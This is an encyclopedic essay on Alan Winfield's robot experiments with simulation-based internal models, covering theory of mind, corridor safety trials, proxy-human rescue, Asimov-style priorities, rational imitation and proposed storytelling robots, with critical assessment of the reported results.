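# Alan Winfield's Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind

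## Theory of mind and the robot that simulates itself

Alan Winfield is a British engineer and emeritus professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England. He co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, the largest robotics laboratory in the United Kingdom according to Nautilus' *Robots Show Us Who We Are*. Over several years, he and his colleagues built robots that carry a simulation of themselves, their surroundings and the other robots nearby. Before acting, the robot simulates each of its possible next actions, and the outcomes affect which one it carries out.

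The group built these robots to study safety, simple ethical rules and imitation, and only later linked them to psychology. In January 2017 Antonio Chella of the University of Palermo asked Winfield to contribute to a journal issue on consciousness in humanoid robots. Winfield (2018) recalls on his blog that he hesitated before agreeing. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) argued that this kind of simulation is a practical basis for an artificial theory of mind, which is the ability to explain and predict one's own actions and those of others. He also argued that his group's robots already show some components of this ability.

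Winfield acknowledges that his argument is retrospective. Nobody designed the experiments as attempts at a theory of mind, and he thinks the robots fall "far short" of a full one. Each experiment measured something else, such as how often a robot came too close to its neighbours, and he later interpreted the results in terms of theory of mind. His interest is partly scientific, because researchers know little about the brain processes that produce theory of mind, and building one in a machine is a way to test ideas about it. It is also partly practical, because robots that work among people will need to anticipate what those people do.

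### What the term covers

Carruthers and Smith (1996), in the *Introduction* to their collection *Theories of Theories of Mind*, point out that "theory of mind" has two uses. It names a field of research that grew out of a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff on chimpanzees, and it names one disputed answer to that field's main question. The field tries to account for the ability to "explain and predict the actions, both of oneself, and of other intelligent agents", a phrase Winfield uses as his working definition.

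This definition is easy to satisfy. Someone who predicts that an oncoming cyclist will carry straight on has predicted the action of an intelligent agent, without considering what the cyclist believes or wants. Most psychologists and philosophers require more. Among the definitions Winfield collects, one from child development requires understanding that people have beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions, and one from the study of animals requires some knowledge of minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) treats theory of mind as another name for "mindreading", the capacity to represent other people's mental states, reason about them and respond to them.

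The standard test reflects the stricter view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes the best-known version, in which a child watches a puppet called Sally put a toy in one place and leave the room. A second puppet, Anne, moves the toy, and the child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A prediction based on the toy's actual position would be wrong, so to answer correctly the child has to attribute a false belief to Sally. Children begin to manage this at around four.

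### Theory theory and simulation theory

There are two main camps in the long dispute over how people do any of this. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both. Steve wants a banana. He believes there are none left at home and that the local grocery has some, and he has just walked out the door. Where is he going?

On the first view, theory theory, you work it out from general rules about how people behave. One rule might be that people who want something tend to go where they think they can get it. You apply the rule to Steve's desire and beliefs, and conclude that he will go to the grocery. The rules may be innate, or each person may learn them alone or pick them up from the surrounding culture, and people can use them without being aware of it. They count as a theory because they explain behavior by mental states in the way a scientific theory explains other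 things by hidden causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* makes this comparison central to the view.

Simulation theory does without most of the rules. You don't need a store of facts about what makes people tick because, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "we just do the ticking for them". You pretend to want a banana and to believe what Steve believes, then make a decision from those pretended inputs as you would for yourself. You decide to go to the grocery, and you attribute that decision to Steve.

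The method is economical, but it works only as far as the other person's decision-making resembles yours. Winfield accepts the same limit for machines. A robot's ability to predict itself is not enough for it to predict any other agent, though it is a good start for predicting robots of its own kind.

Many theorists now combine the two views, and some who defend one accept part of the other. In *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, Carruthers calls himself a theory-theorist but allows that simulation may explain how we attribute beliefs and desires in some cases. He denies that it could be the basis of our whole conception of a mind.

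Winfield takes no side in this debate. He says that he has no principled preference for simulation theory as an account of people, and that he adopted it because engineers can build a simulation inside a robot. That is a good reason for an engineer, but it limits what we can learn about psychology from the robots. If they predict well, that shows simulation is enough for predictions of that kind. People may still predict differently, and a robot built on rules might have done just as well.

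### Forerunners

*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) traces the idea of an internal model to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. In 1992 John Holland, who worked on complex adaptive systems, described internal models that let a system look ahead to the consequences of an action without committing to it. Winfield's name for his mechanism, the consequence engine, comes from Holland's description.

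Others had put simulators into robots before Winfield. In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) credits Josh Bongard and colleagues with a four-legged, starfish-like robot that learned a model of its own body in 2006 and could learn a new one to recover from damage. That robot modelled only itself, but in the same year Richard Vaughan and Mauricio Zuluaga simulated a robot together with its environment. Winfield regards their work as perhaps the first demonstration of a robot using a self-model to avoid unsafe actions.

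The philosopher Daniel Dennett provided a broader framework in 1995 with his Tower of Generate-and-Test, which sorts creatures by how they generate and test possible behaviours. Darwinian creatures, at the lowest level, have designs that vary by mutation, and natural selection kills the failures. Skinnerian creatures, at the second level, try actions in the world and repeat the ones that work. Popperian creatures, at the third, test actions on an internal model first, so a bad idea can fail there without killing the creature. They are named after Karl Popper, who spoke of letting our theories "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, the next level up, borrow tools for thinking from one another, especially language.

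Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, place the robots with a consequence engine on the Popperian floor of the tower. They add that these robots skip the Skinnerian floor, because they do not learn from reward.

### The consequence engine

The engine is a loop that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It begins with a tracker, which locates the robot and the objects around it and measures the speed and direction of anything that moves. In principle the robot could get this information from its own camera, but Blum and colleagues used a commercial motion-capture system that followed reflective markers on every robot and broadcast the positions over a wireless network. Their robots therefore had far better information than a robot in a hospital corridor would have.

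The engine uses these positions to set up the internal model to match the present moment. The model contains copies of the environment, the robot's body with its sensors and motors, and the robot's control program. Because the same program drives the real robot, the simulated robot should respond to a simulated wall much as the real robot would respond to a real one.

The engine then runs a generate-and-test loop. It takes one possible action, simulates the robot carrying it out for a set time while everything else in the model moves too, and records the paths and any collisions. Then it resets the model to the present and does the same with the next action. Each simulated action and its predicted outcome form a what-if sequence.

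An evaluator then scores the outcomes by a standard the designers choose. For safety, Blum and colleagues checked whether any other robot would come closer than a fixed distance. Every action starts with a base value for how well it serves the robot's task, and a dangerous action incurs a penalty, typically a hundred times the largest base value. The controller ordinarily takes the action with the highest total. Even if every action is dangerous, there is still a highest total, so the robot always has an action to choose.

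In 2014, Winfield gave an invented example with a simpler evaluator that only sorts actions into safe and unsafe. A robot is approaching a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead, and it has four possible actions.

| Simulated action | Distance moved | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | Hits the wall |
| Straight ahead | 10 cm | Falls into the hole |
| Ahead right | 20 cm | No collision |
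| Stand still | 0 cm | No collision |

The engine passes the two safe actions to the controller, which picks "ahead right" because standing still wouldn't bring the robot any closer to its destination.

By design, the engine only moderates a controller and never drives the robot itself. The controller could work alone, but it would lack foresight. Winfield boldly concluded from this that adding the engine cannot make a robot less safe. If the engine wrongly classes a safe action as dangerous, the robot is merely more cautious than it needs to be. If it wrongly classes a dangerous action as safe, the controller would have made the same mistake on its own.

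This looks right for each error alone, but the two can occur together. If the engine rejects the safe action that the controller would have chosen and passes a dangerous one instead, the robot is worse off than it would have been without the engine. The argument also covers only an engine that removes options, and Winfield later allowed the engine to also recommend new actions, for instance to prevent an accident.

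### The simulation budget

All this has to happen while the robot is moving, so the speed of the simulator decides how much the robot can consider. Blum and colleagues worked with e-pucks, miniature wheeled robots with a top speed of about 0.1 metres per second, and ran the engine on an ordinary laptop. Their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and the engine started afresh every 0.5 seconds. Each round therefore had

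600 × 0.5 s = 300 s

of simulated time to spend. At top speed an e-puck covers a metre in 10 seconds, which the team judged to be roughly the warning it needs to get out of another robot's way. Looking 10 seconds ahead for each action gives

300 s ÷ 10 s = 30 actions

per round. Thirty is not many. An action in this set-up means heading for one point on a grid laid over the arena, and a grid of six points by five already uses up the whole allowance.

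To reduce computation, the engine ignores target points and other robots outside an "attention area" around the robot, which extends farther in front than behind. In the runs with real robots, this reduced the load to about nine simulations per round. The engine also adjusts how far ahead it simulates, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action is safe, the next round simulates it for 50% longer. If it is dangerous, the engine cuts the time by 20% and immediately simulates the action again.

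Looking further ahead would not always help, even with unlimited computing power. Prediction errors grow with time, and almost any action eventually leads to some danger, so a robot that looked ahead without limit would judge every option unsafe and stop moving. A cruder simplification is that the robot sticks to a single action within each simulated run, because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly if it can switch actions partway. To compensate, the engine discards its results and starts again twice a second.

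It is doubtful how far this would carry over to more complicated machines. In 2014 Winfield cited a simulation of a complex humanoid robot that ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on workstation-grade hardware. At that speed, half a second of computing simulates about an eighth of a second of a single action.

### Two ways of modelling another robot

So far the other robots have moved about in the model. Winfield distinguishes two ways of predicting what they will do, and the choice between them affects how much theory of mind he can claim.

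In the hybrid mode, which Winfield labels ST+TT, the robot simulates itself in full but predicts others with a simple ballistic model, which assumes that they will keep their current direction and speed unless they meet an obstacle. Winfield assigns three sets of experiments to this mode: a robot moves through a busy corridor, two robots meet head-on like pedestrians, and a robot steps in to keep another from danger. He defends the mode by pointing out that people in a crowded corridor also try to predict where strangers are going without considering their state of mind.

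In the pure simulation mode, ST+ST, the robot models the other exactly as it models itself, and can run the whole engine from the other's position. Winfield places both the imitation experiments and the proposal for storytelling robots in this mode. Neither could rely only on a rule about direction and speed, because an imitator has to infer what the other robot was trying to do, and a listener has to reconstruct an episode it never saw. The storytelling robots were still a thought experiment in 2018, so the imitation experiments are the only work in this mode that used actual robots.

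The modes are less distinct than their labels suggest. In the corridor experiment, all the robots are of one type, and Blum and colleagues explain that the simulated neighbours run exactly the same avoidance code as the real ones. The "simple rule" is therefore the neighbour's actual program, but the robot doesn't account for the possibility that the neighbour is looking ahead too.

The pure mode is not pure simulation by a philosopher's standards either. Alvin Goldman, a leading simulation theorist, distinguishes the re-enactment of one mental process by another from simulation in the computer modeller's sense, and holds that only re-enactment matters for theory of mind. Winfield answers that computer modelling matters a great deal for artificial theory of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sharper objection from Susan Hurley. She argued that a process can produce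 a good likeness of someone's mental state while working entirely from stored information, as a computer simulation does, and that such a process would be a form of theory theory. For her, real simulation means reusing one's own mechanisms for acting.

On this account, Winfield's robots combine simulation and theory. They reuse their own control program, the part Hurley would care about, but they run it in a simulated world built from stored physics. In a footnote, Winfield concedes that even the ST+ST version is "not completely theory free".

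## Predicting others for safety and for rescue

### The corridor experiment

The hybrid mode is useful only if a simple prediction of the other robots is good enough to act on. Blum and colleagues tested this in an arena 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide, representing something like a hospital corridor. One e-puck with a consequence engine had to drive from one end to the other. Five e-pucks without engines, the proxy humans, started at random places in its way. They drove straight ahead at fixed speeds and turned aside only when their infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. The team compares them to people walking along the pavement absorbed in their phones.

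The safety limit was 0.22 metres. Grid points had a higher base value nearer the far end and a slightly lower one away from the direct line. Together with the usual penalty for danger, these values kept the robot heading for the goal by the most direct route it predicted to be safe.

For comparison, the team repeated each trial from the same starting positions with a robot that had no engine. It headed straight for the goal and relied on its infrared sensors. The team ran 54 trials of each kind with real robots and 88 in simulation. The table gives the averages. "Time in danger" is the share of the run during which another robot was inside the 0.22-metre limit.

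| | Without engine | With engine |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots: time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Real robots: run time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Real robots: distance | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Simulation: time in danger | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Simulation: run time | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Simulation: distance | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |

The real robot's time in danger fell from roughly 5 seconds per run to about 0.6, so the large improvement is not an artefact of the longer runs. But the robot took 61% longer and travelled 37% further.

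In his 2018 overview, Winfield states the result more strongly, writing that the likelihood of a proxy human coming inside the safety radius "falls to zero" with relatively little extra distance. The data do not quite support that, since some danger remained even in simulation, and with real robots it made up 2% of the run. He also does not mention the extra time.

The real robots did worse than the simulated ones because, in the simulated trials, the engine predicted the other robots with the same simulator that then moved them, so its predictions were almost perfect. Blum and colleagues also discarded the 10–20% of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck against a wall or another robot. The safety limit left little room to spare, since it amounts to a disc 44 centimetres across in a corridor a metre wide. In preliminary tests, 0.2 metres was just under the largest distance at which the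 robot could still get through, so some of the remaining danger may have been unavoidable.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from prediction. The robot with the engine received its neighbours' positions from the motion-capture system, while the robot without one had only its infrared sensors. The team deliberately set the safety distance well beyond the sensors' range, so the robot without the engine had no means of keeping that distance. The experiment did not include a robot that received the motion-capture positions and simply steered away from its nearest neighbour, which would have been a better test of what prediction adds.

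The two accounts also differ on how the robot predicted its neighbours' movements. Winfield calls the model ballistic, with obstacle avoidance added. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, which he co-wrote earlier, says the predictions were not simply ballistic, because the simulated neighbours ran the real robots' control code and reacted to walls and to one another. But in its discussion of limitations, the paper also says that the simulator, in simplified terms, assumes ballistic movement.

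For these robots the descriptions are almost the same, since the control code amounts to "go straight and avoid obstacles". The difference would matter if the neighbours were people. A purely ballistic model needs only a position and a velocity, which a robot could measure for anybody. The corridor robot also needed its neighbours' code. Its designers supplied that in advance, but nobody could supply it for a pedestrian.

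### When both robots look ahead

Only one robot in the corridor had a consequence engine. Blum and colleagues warned that two robots with consequence engines might behave like pedestrians who meet head-on, each alternating between avoiding the other and heading for its goal. They expected random noise to break the deadlock.

Mathias Schmerling at the Humboldt University of Berlin adapted the corridor code to try this, and Chen Yang, one of Winfield's master's students, developed it further. Two robots approach each other, and each engine predicts that the other robot will carry on as it is. Usually one turns first and they pass easily. Sometimes both turn towards the same side at the same moment, which makes both predictions wrong, and they sidestep in a "dance" until they get past each other. Winfield later presented these wrong predictions as a simple case of false belief.

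It is less clear how often this happens, and with which robots. In the June 2018 overview, Winfield reports five runs, four uneventful and one with a dance, and does not specify whether the robots were real. That September, in Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), he put the rate at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10 and explained that all the results he showed came from simulation. Yang had got the experiment working with real e-pucks only in the previous week. In one simulated dance, each robot turned five times before they got clear, and Winfield could not yet explain what had ended the impasse. He thought random differences in the robots' starting directions almost certainly explained why only some trials produced a dance.

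Three years later, Winfield and Blackmore reported the four-in-five result as coming from real robots, and illustrated it with the figure from the 2018 overview. Given the dates, the runs in that figure were most likely simulated. Real e-pucks may well have produced the same dance afterwards, but Winfield and Blackmore give no separate count for them. One dance in five runs is also too little data to estimate how often it occurs.

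### Rescuing a proxy human

In these two experiments, the robot predicted what others would do to keep itself safe. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) had already used the same kind of prediction to protect someone else in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They begin with an imagined scene in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions, and the engine scores the outcome of each for the robot and the person, where 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is fatal.

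| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

The robot then applies a two-part rule:

- IF the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose an action that is safe for the robot.
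- ELSE choose the action that is least dangerous for the human.

Here the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They are not equal, so the ELSE branch applies and the robot goes ahead right. It accepts a score of 4 for itself, although two other actions would have given it a 0. The team notes that this closely matches the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm by doing nothing, but they do not suggest that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

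The rule ignores harm to the robot when a rescue is possible, so the robot would drive into the hole to improve the human's score by a single point. If the human will fall in no matter what the robot does, the human's scores are all equal, and the robot protects itself.

In the real experiment, e-puck robots played both the rescuer and the proxy human. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across. The rescuer received its position as data, but the proxy human could not detect it. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that the "collision" scored as 4 in the table was only ordinary obstacle avoidance. The rescuer drove into the proxy human's path, and the proxy human's own sensors made it turn away from the rescuer and therefore from the hole.

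To choose among about 30 possible actions instead of four, the team scored each action with a weighted sum. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), the sum covered how close the action would bring the robot to its goal and to the proxy humans, and whether it would leave the robot or a proxy human in danger. The team chose the weights so that the robot behaved as the IF/ELSE rule requires.

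Winfield and colleagues report that the rescuer intercepted the proxy human in every run and then went on to its own goal, though they don't say how many runs there were. The engine assumed that the proxy human would continue in a straight line at its current speed. Real e-pucks drift a little, but the engine corrected for this by making a new prediction every half second, and the error shrank as the robots drew closer.

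The robot had a good deal of help. At top speed, it covered 1 metre in the time the proxy human covered 0.7. As in the corridor experiment, it relied on a tracking system, and on a laptop to run the simulator because the e-puck's own computer was not powerful enough. The designers had also fixed the model of the surroundings in advance, so the robot could not have coped with a change in them.

### Two proxy humans in danger

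In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) recalls that the team wanted to report more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a second proxy human, which started at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one proxy human 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

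In the 14 failures, the robot had time to save one proxy human but reached neither. Videos showed it dithering. It started towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost too much time to reach either. Because the engine keeps nothing from one round to the next, the robot doesn't take into account a rescue already under way when it chooses again.

Noise made the successes possible. The robots never started from exactly the same spots or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine predicted danger for one proxy human slightly before the other. The rescuer then set off towards that one. Once that proxy human was safe, the problem was the same as with a single proxy human, and occasionally the rescuer had time for a second rescue.

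The team could have programmed a rule for choosing between the two. Winfield says they left it out because ethicists should decide on such a rule, and because the team wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. The first reason is sound if the rule has to rank people. But a simpler way to stop the dithering is to have the robot stick with whichever rescue it has begun, which requires no view about who matters more. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had thought of this. In *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that faces two equally bad options picks one at random and does not reconsider.

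Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also rebuilt the scene as a program on a five-by-five grid so they could check it with a model checker, software that examines every course a program can take. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that both humans always survive, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person who needs help. They did prove that if the robot detects that a person is in danger and has a safe path to them, that person does not fall in. This does not settle the dithering problem, because the robot never had to choose between two people it could reach. Whenever both humans were in danger at once in the grid version, the hole already blocked the robot's path to one of them.

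### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) repeated the rescue experiment with NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. The arena contained two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. One NAO had the engine and the other was the proxy human.

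This rescuer worked out where the proxy human was going by comparing the direction of its gaze with the directions of the two tables and choosing the table at the smaller angle. It then assumed that the other robot would walk there in a straight line. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a preprint of the paper, describes this as a low-fidelity simulation that treats movement as ballistic. The method improves on the e-puck version, which only extended the other robot's current heading. The improvement is small, because there were just two possible goals and the experimenters had programmed both robots to look where they were going. An overhead tracking system again supplied each robot's position and the direction it faced.

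The rescuer considered at most five actions: walking to either table, or to one of three points along the other robot's predicted path. It ignored any point that it could not reach first. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. It then scored the safety of each robot by its final distance *d* from the dangerous table, in metres:

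safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A robot scores about 0.08 if it ends up at the dangerous table, 0.5 if it stops 25 centimetres away, and 0.92 if it stops half a metre away. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) use the same function in a robot that becomes competitive or aggressive with a change to one line of code.

The rescuer combined these scores into a single desirability value for each action. If the proxy human's predicted safety was 0.75 or less, meaning the proxy would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the rescuer used that score alone. Otherwise, desirability depended on the rescuer's own safety and on whether the action followed or ignored an order, with the order carrying more weight. This puts human safety before obedience and obedience before self-preservation, as Asimov's three laws require.

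Four experiments tested that order of priority, using the same code throughout and showing five trials of each:

- **Self-preservation.** The rescuer started out for the dangerous table while the proxy human stood still and gave no order. It went to the safe table instead.
- **Obedience.** The proxy human told it aloud to go to the dangerous table, and it went.
- **Human safety.** The proxy human walked towards the danger. The rescuer left its own route and blocked the way, although this took it closer to the danger than the proxy human ever got.
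- **Human safety against an order.** The proxy human ordered the rescuer to the safe table and then walked towards the dangerous one. The rescuer stopped it first and carried out the order afterwards.

The robots behaved as intended, but the designers had written the priorities into the formula. The experiments therefore show that the predictions were accurate enough for the formula to work in a simple scene, not that the robot can work out priorities for itself. The rescuer's speed also made interception easier, since it walked at up to 8 centimetres per second and the proxy human at 3. Winfield said in his 2025 talk that there were still no real-world ethical robots.

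The NAO robots also had trouble when two people were in danger. Winfield reports that in three of five trials, the rescuer set out towards one proxy human and then switched to the other. He calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". Vanderelst and Winfield had already tried to limit needless switching by having the robot adopt a new action only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2. The dilemma trials used the same code, so that margin was evidently not enough to prevent this.

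### A warning that changes the model

By default, the rescuer treated every proxy human as unaware of the danger. Winfield writes that in some experiments it could call out "danger!" first. If the proxy human replied "ok, understood", the rescuer changed its model of that robot from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on towards the danger. He describes this as the rescuer modifying its belief about the proxy human. He doesn't give the number of trials, so we can't tell how reliably it worked.

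Technically, this is a label with two values and a fixed phrase that switches it. The predicted path doesn't change, because the proxy human is still heading for the danger. But whether the rescuer steps in now depends on whether the other robot has acknowledged the warning. In the other rescue experiments, it depended only on the proxy human's position and movement and, for the NAO robots, where it was looking.

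In a later version of the system, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the single desirability score with explicit rules in order of priority, so that people could inspect the robot's decisions and check them formally. They kept the simple model of the human, which assumes that the person walks in a straight line towards an object and does not know which objects are dangerous.

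## Inferring goals and exchanging stories

A robot can avoid or intercept another robot by guessing where it is heading. Imitation is harder because the learner has to work out which of the demonstrator's movements served a purpose, or it will copy the pointless ones too. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, took an approach to this problem from research on infants and tested it on two NAO robots.

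### What infants copy

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old children an adult who switched on a light by bending over and touching it with her head. The children later did the same. In 2002 György Gergely and colleagues found that if the adult's hands were busy, the children tended to use their own hands instead, as if they had worked out that she used her head only because she had to. Psychologists call this selective copying rational imitation.

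Malinda Carpenter and colleagues found something similar in 2005 with a toy mouse, which an adult hopped or slid across a table. Children copied the style of movement less often if the mouse ended up in a toy house, presumably because they thought the goal was to get it inside.

Some psychologists doubt that infants reason about goals here. One rival account is that infants copy less when a movement is harder to reproduce, and bending down to a lamp is harder without free hands to lean on. Another is that the results depend only on what catches the infants' attention. Vanderelst and Winfield think neither account fits all the data. For example, 12-month-olds ignore the head touch if the adult's hands are fixed to the table, but 9-month-olds don't. If difficulty were the explanation, children would have to get worse at copying movements as they grew. Vanderelst and Winfield also find the reasoning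 account too vague, so that its defenders can make it fit almost any result afterwards.

### The cost difference model

The children already know how to switch on a light by hand, and most of those who copy the head touch use their hands first, so it is unclear why they try the clumsy method at all. As an alternative explanation, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that an observer can only estimate how much effort an unfamiliar action takes. If a competent person does something that looks wasteful, the estimate may be wrong, and the observer can find out by trying the action. This fits with findings that infants copy inefficient actions more often from people they know or trust.

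The model turns part of this idea into a procedure. The observer records the demonstration as a series of states, which for these robots are positions on the floor. It then plans its own cheapest route from the first position to the last, as if it stood where the demonstrator started and faced the same obstacles. It compares the two costs:

ΔE = |Ê(observed) − Ê(planned)| × S

Here Ê is estimated energy use, and S is a weight for how noticeable that part of the demonstration is. If ΔE is below a fixed threshold, the final position is enough to explain what the demonstrator did, and the observer copies only that. Otherwise, the observer adds the demonstrator's halfway position as an intermediate goal, plans a new route through it and compares the energy estimates again. If the difference is still too large, it adds the quarter points, and so on, through sets of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17 positions.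 It stops at the first set that brings the difference below the threshold and treats every position in that set except the starting point as one of the demonstrator's goals.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the direct route is 2 metres long, the demonstrator walks 3 metres and the threshold is 0.5 metres. The difference is 1 metre, so the final position alone does not explain the route. Adding the halfway position might make the planned route 2.9 metres long, reducing the difference to 0.1 metres, and the search stops. If a table had blocked the direct route, the observer's first plan would have been about 3 metres long, and the observer would have added no intermediate goal.

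The weight S is meant for cases like the toy house, where a striking outcome makes the movements before it matter less. Vanderelst and Winfield kept it at 1 throughout, so their experiments did not test it.

### Needless and forced detours

The arena for the experiments measured 3 by 2.5 metres, with small tables as the obstacles and the target. An overhead system again tracked everything. The imitator planned its routes on a grid with points 10 centimetres apart, leaving out any point within half a metre of an obstacle. It used the length of a route as the measure of the energy it would use. The imitator started from a different place than the demonstrator, so copying a goal and copying a path gave visibly different results.

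| What the demonstrator did | Imitator's plan for the demonstrator | What the imitator then did |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to the target | Straight | Walked straight to the target |
| Took a detour with nothing in the way | Straight | Walked to the target via the demonstrator's halfway position |
| Took a detour because obstacles blocked the way | The same detour | Walked straight to the target |

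The needless detour corresponds to the adult with free hands, and the forced detour to the adult with busy hands. The robot copied the detour only when the demonstrator could have avoided it, as the infants did with the head touch. The analogy is a little strained, because it assumes that an infant who sees an adult with busy hands would plan a head touch as the obvious solution. Vanderelst and Winfield anticipate this objection and point out that a few infants use their heads without seeing anyone else do it.

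In his 2018 overview, Winfield describes the imitator as having inferred the demonstrator's intentions. He leaves out a fourth condition that complicates this description. The obstacles were in place, but this time the experimenters had explicitly programmed the demonstrator to follow the detour, as they had when nothing was in the way. The imitator still ignored the detour. Vanderelst and Winfield included this condition as a control and conclude that the imitator does not take the demonstrator's internal intention into account. It infers the goals that would make the observed route reasonable, and these can differ from the demonstrator's actual goals. A person watching would probably have made the same mistake.

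The inferred goals are also crude. The intermediate goal is wherever the demonstrator was halfway through the demonstration, even if it was heading somewhere else. And because the model compares only costs, it can't distinguish a robot that went around the left of an obstacle from one that took an equally long route around the right. On similar grounds, Vanderelst and Winfield predict that changing the order of the actions in a demonstration shouldn't change how much of it children copy.

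In a second experiment, the imitator learned a better route. The team removed part of the arena from the imitator's planning grid, so its planned route to the target included a pointless detour. The robot then watched a demonstrator walk straight to the target. The formula uses only the size of the difference, not its sign, so the robot also copies a demonstration that is much shorter than its own plan. The robot kept adding the demonstrator's positions until five of them formed a corridor through the missing part of its grid. It took the shorter route in all three trials.

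This learning is useful, but the imitator inferred the other robot's goals poorly. Because its planner was faulty, it attributed three intermediate goals to a robot that was just walking in a straight line. Neither experiment had the imitator try a copied action, measure the effort it took and then decide whether to keep it, although Vanderelst and Winfield gave this as the reason for copying.

Winfield classes this work as pure simulation, but the imitator ran only a route planner from the demonstrator's position, not a full simulation of a body with sensors and motors. Still, the robot used the same planner for its own walking, and here applied it to the other robot's starting point and obstacles. That is closer to putting oneself in another's place than anything in the corridor or rescue experiments, whether or not it counts as reading a mind.

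### The storytelling proposal

An imitator can learn only from what it sees another robot do. A robot with a consequence engine carries out only one of the actions it simulates, so other robots never see most of what the engine produces. Winfield proposes that robots use storytelling to share what imitation misses.

The idea of robots telling each other stories came from the psychologist Richard Gregory, after whom Dennett named his Gregorian creatures. In *When robots start telling each other stories…* (Robohub, 2013; first published on his own blog in 2012), Winfield recalls that about six years earlier Gregory told him that when his robots started telling each other stories, "then you'll really be onto something". At that point Winfield imagined simple robots that remembered all their movements and passed on fragments of these "life stories" by imitation. The consequence engine later gave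 him another way for robots to exchange stories. *When robots tell each other stories* (Winfield, 2017) proposed this new version and described what it would allow "if it could be built". It was still a thought experiment in the 2018 overview.

It would work like this:

1. Robot A simulates an action in its internal model and records the predicted outcome, as it does anyway when choosing what to do.
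2. Instead of discarding this what-if sequence, A turns it into a sentence and speaks it aloud.
3. Robot B, which is of the same kind, picks up the sentence with its microphone and recognises the words.
4. B converts the words back into a what-if sequence and puts it in the place of one that its own engine would have generated.
5. B runs the sequence in its internal model and evaluates the consequences.

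In Winfield's terms, B has then "imagined" A's story. He calls the story fictional if A never carried out the action, as in "if I had turned left I would have collided with a wall". A story about something A did is historical, as in "I turned right and reached my goal". A fictional story is only a prediction about an action A decided against, and the wall in it is real. Winfield and Blackmore concede that "narrated cognition" would be a more accurate name and use "story" as shorthand.

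### What the listener understands

Winfield and Blackmore think the story arguably means something to robot B, because B can simulate the events and so in a sense experience what its sensors would register. This argument has some merit. Unlike a tape recorder, which could only repeat the sentence about the wall, B could use the sentence to work out details it omits, such as how long the robot would take to reach the wall. The words are connected to a model of bodies and obstacles that B also uses to get around.

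But Winfield assumes that the designers program both robots so that each word stands for the same part of an action sequence. B therefore never has to work out what A means, and it couldn't discover that A was using a word differently. B can also simulate A's turn by simulating its own, because their bodies and control programs match. A robot with different wheels or sensors would get a different result from the same words.

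Step 5 also has a gap, because B's engine ordinarily models B's own surroundings. If B simulates "turn left" from where it is standing, there may be no wall on its left, and it will predict a harmless turn. To reconstruct what A described, B would need to know where A was, which way it was facing and what was around it. Winfield's example sentences don't include any of this. Adding it looks feasible, since the robots could report positions as well as actions. Without it, B would be testing A's idea in its own situation, which might be useful but wouldn't let it understand what happened to A.

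In the basic version, even a correctly reconstructed story would have no lasting effect, because the engine clears its memory after every round. Winfield has suggested letting the listener change its model after hearing a story, for instance by adding a hole that another robot had warned about. Robots could then learn about dangers they had never encountered, which would be better evidence of communication than replaying a sentence.

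### A robot that explains itself

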